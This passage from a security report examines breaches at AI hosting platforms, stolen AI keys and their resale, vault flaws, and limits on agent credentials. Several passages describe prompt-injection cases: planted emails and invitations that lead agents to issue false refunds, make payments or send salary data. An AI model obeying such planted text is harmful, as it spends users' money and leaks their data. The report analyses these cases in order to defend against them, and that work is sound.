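Railway's set-up seems closest to the second of the three encryption modes, in which a key-management service holds the master key and logs each request. The logs were only partly useful because they didn't identify individual values, so Railway couldn't tell each customer which keys to replace. Cooper reports that Railway instead advised every user to replace every variable and asked AI providers to revoke all the keys stored with Railway.

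That advice was hard to follow at first because Railway had paused deployments, so customers could not release new versions of their applications. A customer who cancelled an old key immediately might have broken a running application with no way to give it the new key. Builds were working again for all plans by 22:49 UTC on 22 October.

Railway also confirmed that the attacker had obtained 1,852 users' tokens for outside accounts, such as GitHub. It revoked the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts.

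### Northflank's warning

Northflank, another hosting company, disclosed a breach on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted." This was a precaution and doesn't show that the attacker decrypted them all. Northflank had not disclosed how the attacker got in or how many customers were affected, so the scale of its breach can't be compared with Railway's 1.85%.

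Northflank responded quickly to an alert from Wiz. The alert arrived at 11:43 UTC, an engineer looked at it a minute later, and the first change to the network rules followed at 12:02. But the attacker may have been inside for much longer than those 19 minutes. By the end of the day, customers had begun to report unauthorised use of their AI keys.

After the breach, Northflank turned on audit logs for all customers, including those on free plans, so some customers presumably had no audit logs during the breach.

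### What thieves did with the AI keys

A thief can easily make money from stolen AI model keys by selling access to the models while the keys' owners pay the bill. Railway estimates the unauthorised charges on its customers' keys at about $740,000. It thinks the keys were meant for resale to people who train their own models on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover any charges they won't refund. Antipov reports that the attacker also requested secrets for databases, cloud services and payment systems, but Railway found no evidence of access to customers' databases.

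*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October. One of them, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Unconfirmed reports on social media describe other losses, including the theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored at Railway. No shared flaw connects the breaches, and nobody has proved that one group was behind them all.

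Read and McCarthy traced two stolen company keys for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers. Someone first tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft from the hosting company. For the next few days, a small program used each key for 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the key still worked.

On the fourth day, the thieves began using one of the keys heavily. They tried it on models from several developers, looked up the account's limits and then made about 800,000 calls over thirty hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The calls stopped when the key was dealt with. According to Bot Mutiny, citing a BleepingComputer report, the two keys together accounted for about 2.5 million calls and $100,000 in charges.

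The timing matters for deciding how urgently to replace a key. Hardly any company could have replaced its keys before the first test. But a company that replaced this one within three days would have limited the thief to a few hundred calls at most, a tiny fraction of what followed. Two cases are too few to show that other thieves would wait as long, and a thief with a database password might need to use it only once.

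### Flaws in vault software

Moving keys into a vault also means depending on the vault's code. In August 2025, Cyata, which later reported the flaws in Anthropic's Git server, disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur, two widely used vaults.

The most serious Vault flaw, CVE-2025-6000, let a highly privileged operator run programs on the machine that hosted the vault. HashiCorp fixed it in version 1.20.1. Other flaws weakened Vault's limits on repeated login attempts and its multi-factor authentication. In CyberArk's Conjur, an attacker with no valid login could combine several flaws to take control of the server, starting by bypassing Conjur's login method for Amazon cloud machines. CyberArk has released fixes.

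These are familiar kinds of bug, similar to those in n8n. Software that connects to a vault can also have flaws, as n8n's external-secrets feature did.

This doesn't mean that a company's keys are safer in n8n's database. A vault has a single purpose and relatively few functions, whereas n8n has to run code that its users write. But if many systems share a vault that hasn't been patched, a small breach could become a very large one.

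### Which losses an external vault would have changed

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how much damage vaults prevent. Corvic and the CapSeal team tested their own designs. A breached hosting company could compare customers who kept their keys in an outside vault with those who did not, but neither Railway nor Northflank seems to have done so. The judgments in the table are therefore inferences from the published accounts. They assume that the customer (or, for Composio and Klue, the platform) had kept its secrets in a separate vault and fetched them when needed.

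| Loss | Probable effect of a vault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variables at Vercel | Prevented, if the vault login was marked sensitive | The attacker is known to have read only ordinary variables |
| Variables decrypted at Railway | Made visible, and perhaps shortened | The attacker would have needed to use each customer's vault login |
| Variables in Railway's build records | Prevented, except for secrets used in builds | The records contained whatever the builds received |
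| Variables at Northflank and Trigger.dev | Probably as at Railway | Neither company has explained the attacker's route |
| Connections leaked from Composio | Unclear | The attacker could run code where Composio executed tools |
| Tokens stolen from Klue | Unchanged | The malicious code ran in the service that used the tokens |
| Passwords found in Salesforce records after the Drift theft | Unchanged | People had pasted them into support cases |
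| A refund caused by planted text | Unchanged | The agent never needed to see the key |

The Railway case shows why a vault often delays attackers without stopping them. An application hosted there would need a login to fetch its keys from an outside vault, and the simplest place to store that login is another Railway variable. An attacker who decrypted that variable could have used the login to fetch the keys. But this would have taken an extra step for each customer, and an attacker searching thousands of variables for AI keys might not have bothered.

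The customer would also have had the vault's log, which normally records each time a secret is read. If it showed no reads from unfamiliar addresses on 21 October, the customer could have replaced only the vault login. Railway's customers had no such record for the variables they stored on Railway and had to replace everything. The log would help less with software that fetches secrets on a schedule, as n8n does.

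In the Bedrock key theft, a broker that issued credentials valid for an hour would probably have helped more than a vault that handed over a permanent key. The first test might still have worked, since it came within 30 minutes. But the 800,000 calls began four days later, after the stolen credential would have expired. To make them, the thieves would have had to get new credentials, either by staying inside the hosting company or by copying the login the application used for the broker.

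A company can also avoid giving an outside service a key. On AWS, a customer can create a role, which is a set of permissions, and let another company's account use it through temporary credentials. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an attacker abused this arrangement between 14 and 26 October. The attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to take on the roles that Qubole's customers had created for it.

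A customer's vault would not have stopped that first step, because AWS was correctly honouring permissions the customer had granted. Removing the role would end that access. But the attacker also collected secrets inside the customers' accounts and checked which worked, and each working secret would remain usable until its owner replaced it.

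## Limits on scope, lifetime and permitted actions

The shop can keep its Stripe key in a vault or behind a proxy and still lose money if an email persuades the agent to refund somebody else's order, because Stripe receives a valid request. To prevent this, the shop has to narrow what the key permits or check each refund before it goes through. Limits on how long a credential works and where it can be used from help mainly if the credential is stolen.

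### Why a valid token is not enough

Surapani and colleagues describe the same weakness in a longer chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can identify which program is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

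This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with one more intermediary. Stronger proof of identity would not help, because the right program did send the request. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when authority is handed over once, such as from a user to an app, but doesn't cover chains of agents that pass work to one another.

### Narrower scopes

The simplest limit is a restricted Stripe key that can only create refunds. Most of the work is in setting it up, because someone has to determine which permissions each workflow needs, and a workflow fails if they miss one. Restricting keys is worthwhile even for a company with a vault, because a vault does little about excessive permissions, as Corvic's researchers acknowledged.

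Even a narrow scope restricts only the type of action, such as making transfers, and not the payee or amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that finer scopes would not solve this because a service would need one for every combination of payee and amount. Some amounts also aren't known until the job is running, as when a user asks an agent to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance". An extension to OAuth, RFC 9396, lets an app request permission for an exact amount and payee, but the app then needs a new permission for every call.

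### Rule-specific tokens

Workflow platforms had this problem before they had agents. IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which researchers call a trigger-action platform, lets people connect online services and household devices with rules such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* that such a platform hold only tokens that work for a particular rule. An attacker who took over the platform could then do little more than run the rules its users had already written.

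An earlier version of the study, *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), examined 24 IFTTT connectors in detail. Eighteen had access to functions of the outside service that no IFTTT rule could use, with an average of 26 such functions each. IFTTT did not offer file deletion through its Google Drive connector because of the risk, but the connector's token could still delete files.

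The 2017 abstract reports 18 out of 24 connectors as "75% of IFTTT's channels", which is too broad a generalization. The team picked eight of the most used of IFTTT's 297 connectors and all 16 that controlled physical devices and could be tested, so the 24 were not a random sample. For the connectors studied, 18 is a conservative minimum.

The outside services were partly responsible for IFTTT's broad access. Of the 128 whose consent screens the team recorded, 122 gave users an all-or-nothing choice, and 107 connections used a vague scope, such as one named "ifttt". IFTTT also asked for consent only once per service, for convenience, so it had to request enough access for any rule the user might write later. Asking for each rule would have been safer, but users would have faced a consent screen every time.

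The proposed design avoids the extra screens by splitting the platform in two. An app on the user's phone holds a powerful "transfer token" for each service and never sends it to the platform. When the user creates a rule, the app exchanges the transfer tokens for rule-specific ones and gives only those to the platform. A rule-specific token permits one function and can also fix that function's inputs, for example allowing a thermostat to be set only to 68°F.

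The service where the trigger happened signs a short-lived statement that the event occurred for this user, and the platform must present this statement along with the token before it can act. The oven's service checks the signature, the time, the user and the function, and refuses to turn off the oven if there was no smoke alarm.

In tests with prototype services, these checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule. Throughput fell from 96.46 to 94.03 requests a second, or 2.5%, but the measurements varied by more than that, so the drop may be noise. The greater drawback is that every outside service has to issue and check the new tokens. The design also does not stop an intruder from reading the data that passes through the platform.

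It would suit the fixed parts of the shop's workflow better than it would suit the agent. An email triggers the refund, so a signed statement that an email had arrived would be true even if an attacker sent it. The agent chooses the refund amount only afterwards, so nobody can write the amount into the token in advance.

### Lifetime, holder and address

A stolen mailbox token that expires after an hour gives an attacker at most an hour of access, while a stolen static key works until someone replaces it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends short-lived credentials that renew automatically and calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, though its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

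A short access-token lifetime makes little difference if the attacker also has the refresh token. Fernandes and colleagues noted in 2018 that platforms store whatever they need to renew their tokens. An attacker who takes over a platform therefore has access for as long as the operators of the outside services take to learn of the breach, plus one token lifetime. The Drift tokens for Salesforce stayed valid for 12 days after the first known theft. If an attacker could renew tokens for that long, cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes would shorten the attacker's access by at most 55 minutes.

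Expiry also interrupts legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues observe that a token can expire in the middle of a job or stay valid after the job is finished. The 14-day session limit on Stripe's MCP server will eventually stop an unattended agent.

With DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, the client signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. However, Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator* that OAuth 2.1 and MCP authorization still default to bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, and don't specify where a client should keep its keys. If the shop's platform stored the signing key beside the token, an intruder would copy both. Fernandes and colleagues had rejected an older kind of signed token for the same reason.

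Ganesan would keep the key in secure hardware that never releases it. A separate program would control the key and sign only for agents it had started. The surrounding software, not the model, would supply the service's address, so planted text could not redirect a signature to an attacker's server. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and accepts that a misled agent could still misuse any service it has permission to call.

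An address allow-list takes less work to set up and works even with a static key. The service accepts a key only from network addresses that the key's owner has listed. This would stop someone from using the shop's Stripe key on their own server, but not an intruder who sends requests from the shop's machine. It also blocks legitimate customers when their addresses change, as happened to some Composio customers after the breach.

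### Rules that check each action

None of these limits stops the shop's own agent from requesting the false refund. Ordinary code, for example in a gateway, can block that request by checking each proposed call against a rule.

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $50. The agent then can't refund a stranger's $900 order, however persuasive the email. An attacker could still get $5,000 by sending a hundred emails, so the shop also caps total refunds at $500 a day, which is then the most it can lose this way in a day. These limits also affect honest customers. Someone returning a $60 lamp has to wait for a person to approve the refund, and refunds for a faulty batch of lamps could use up the daily total by noon.

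Sharma and colleagues object that a cap is a poor substitute for knowing what the user wanted. A $500 limit lets an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. For refunds, the shop can do better by checking its records to confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. These checks block a refund on somebody else's order even when the amount is under the cap, but they don't catch a customer who lies about their own order.

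Where a rule is enforced matters as much as its wording. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put a check, using the example of a calendar assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. An invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check inside the agent's software can refuse because it has access to the user's original request and can trace the address to the invitation. It doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack, but it can't stop calls that bypass that software. A check at the email service covers every call, but it has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through.

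The shop could reasonably put a cap in both the n8n workflow and a separate gateway. The workflow cap can use the order record, but anyone who takes over n8n can remove it. The gateway cap survives that takeover if the gateway alone holds the Stripe key. Limits on reading are harder to write, because each order lookup may be legitimate even when thousands of them together copy the customer database. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses an agent's task to limit how much information it gathers in total.

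Sharma and colleagues derive the rule from the user's request. Each service uses a language model once, before the task starts, to translate the request into the exact call it should expect. If the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance and Citi reports $400, the paying bank accepts $100 and refuses $101. Citi signs its figure, so the agent can't alter it. A call that doesn't match goes to the user for a decision.

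In the team's own benchmark, all 100 ordinary tasks went through and all 634 altered calls failed. The results assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user has read it carefully and that the service's model translates it correctly. The closest thing the shop's agent has to such a request is the customer's email, and a rule derived from that email would authorise the refund the attacker asked for.

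### Human approval

Mistaken payments, deletions and publications can be impossible to reverse, so many designs ask a person to approve these actions first. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the server that issues tokens obtain the approval itself, for instance through a notification on the user's phone. They consider a click in the agent's own window insufficient, because a compromised platform could report a click that nobody made.

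The approval also has to come from a person, not just from a person's credential. October's malicious LiteLLM release was approved with a stolen token. In Ganesan's design, the approver's own device displays the exact action and signs it, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different action.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude, however, that approval by phone can't keep up with autonomous agents. If the shop handled 200 refunds a day and each took a minute to check, approvals would occupy someone for three hours and 20 minutes a day. Requiring approval for only the 20 largest would take 20 minutes, and the cap and the order check would cover the rest.

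Too many prompts also make people careless. In the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, 26 of the 100 tasks needed at least five tool calls, each of which would trigger a prompt if users had to approve every call. They expect users in that position to turn on automatic approval. Surapani and colleagues also warn of mechanical clicking and broad "remember my approval" settings, and consider the right number of prompts an open research question. They suggest that each prompt show the action, its details and the sources that influenced it, and let the person accept, refuse or narrow the request. In the shop, "Refund $900?" looks routine, but showing the customer's email beside the name on the order would reveal the fraud.

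| Loss at the shop | Measure that limits it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An email causes a refund on a stranger's order | Rule that checks the order record | Lies about the customer's own order |
| Many small false refunds | Daily total | Losses up to the total |
| A thief uses the Stripe key for payouts | Restricted key | Refunds |
| A thief uses the Stripe key from another machine | Address allow-list | Calls from the shop's own machine |
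| A thief keeps reading the mailbox | One-hour token | Continued access, if the thief has the refresh token |
| A thief finds a mailbox token in a log | DPoP, if the mail service checks it | Use by a thief who also controls the signing key |
| An intruder on the platform issues refunds | Cap in a separate gateway | Refunds up to the cap |
| The agent deletes customer records | Human approval | Requests that a tired approver accepts |

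### What has been adopted

No major workflow platform seems to have adopted the whole 2018 design, but research on the problem has continued. *Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) is a platform that imitates IFTTT but also keeps users' data confidential from its operator. *Ruledger* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) is designed to ensure that a platform executes rules faithfully.

The platforms were probably not the main obstacle, since Fernandes and colleagues ran a version of their design through Zapier without changing Zapier's system. The outside services would have had to do the work, largely to protect against breaches at another company. Surapani and colleagues see the same problem with agents today, where the operators of tool servers would bear the burden of finer checks while others gained most of the benefit.

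Some of these limits are already in use. Stripe offers restricted keys for agents, and MCP lets a client start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. Surapani and colleagues report that agents on Amazon's Bedrock Agents use short-lived credentials and that AWS checks every call against a list of permitted actions. The credential identifies the agent but not the person it is working for, so AWS can't check whether that person asked for the action.

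Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If a company installs a server that uses a static key, it can restrict the key's access or set an expiry date only as far as the issuing service allows.
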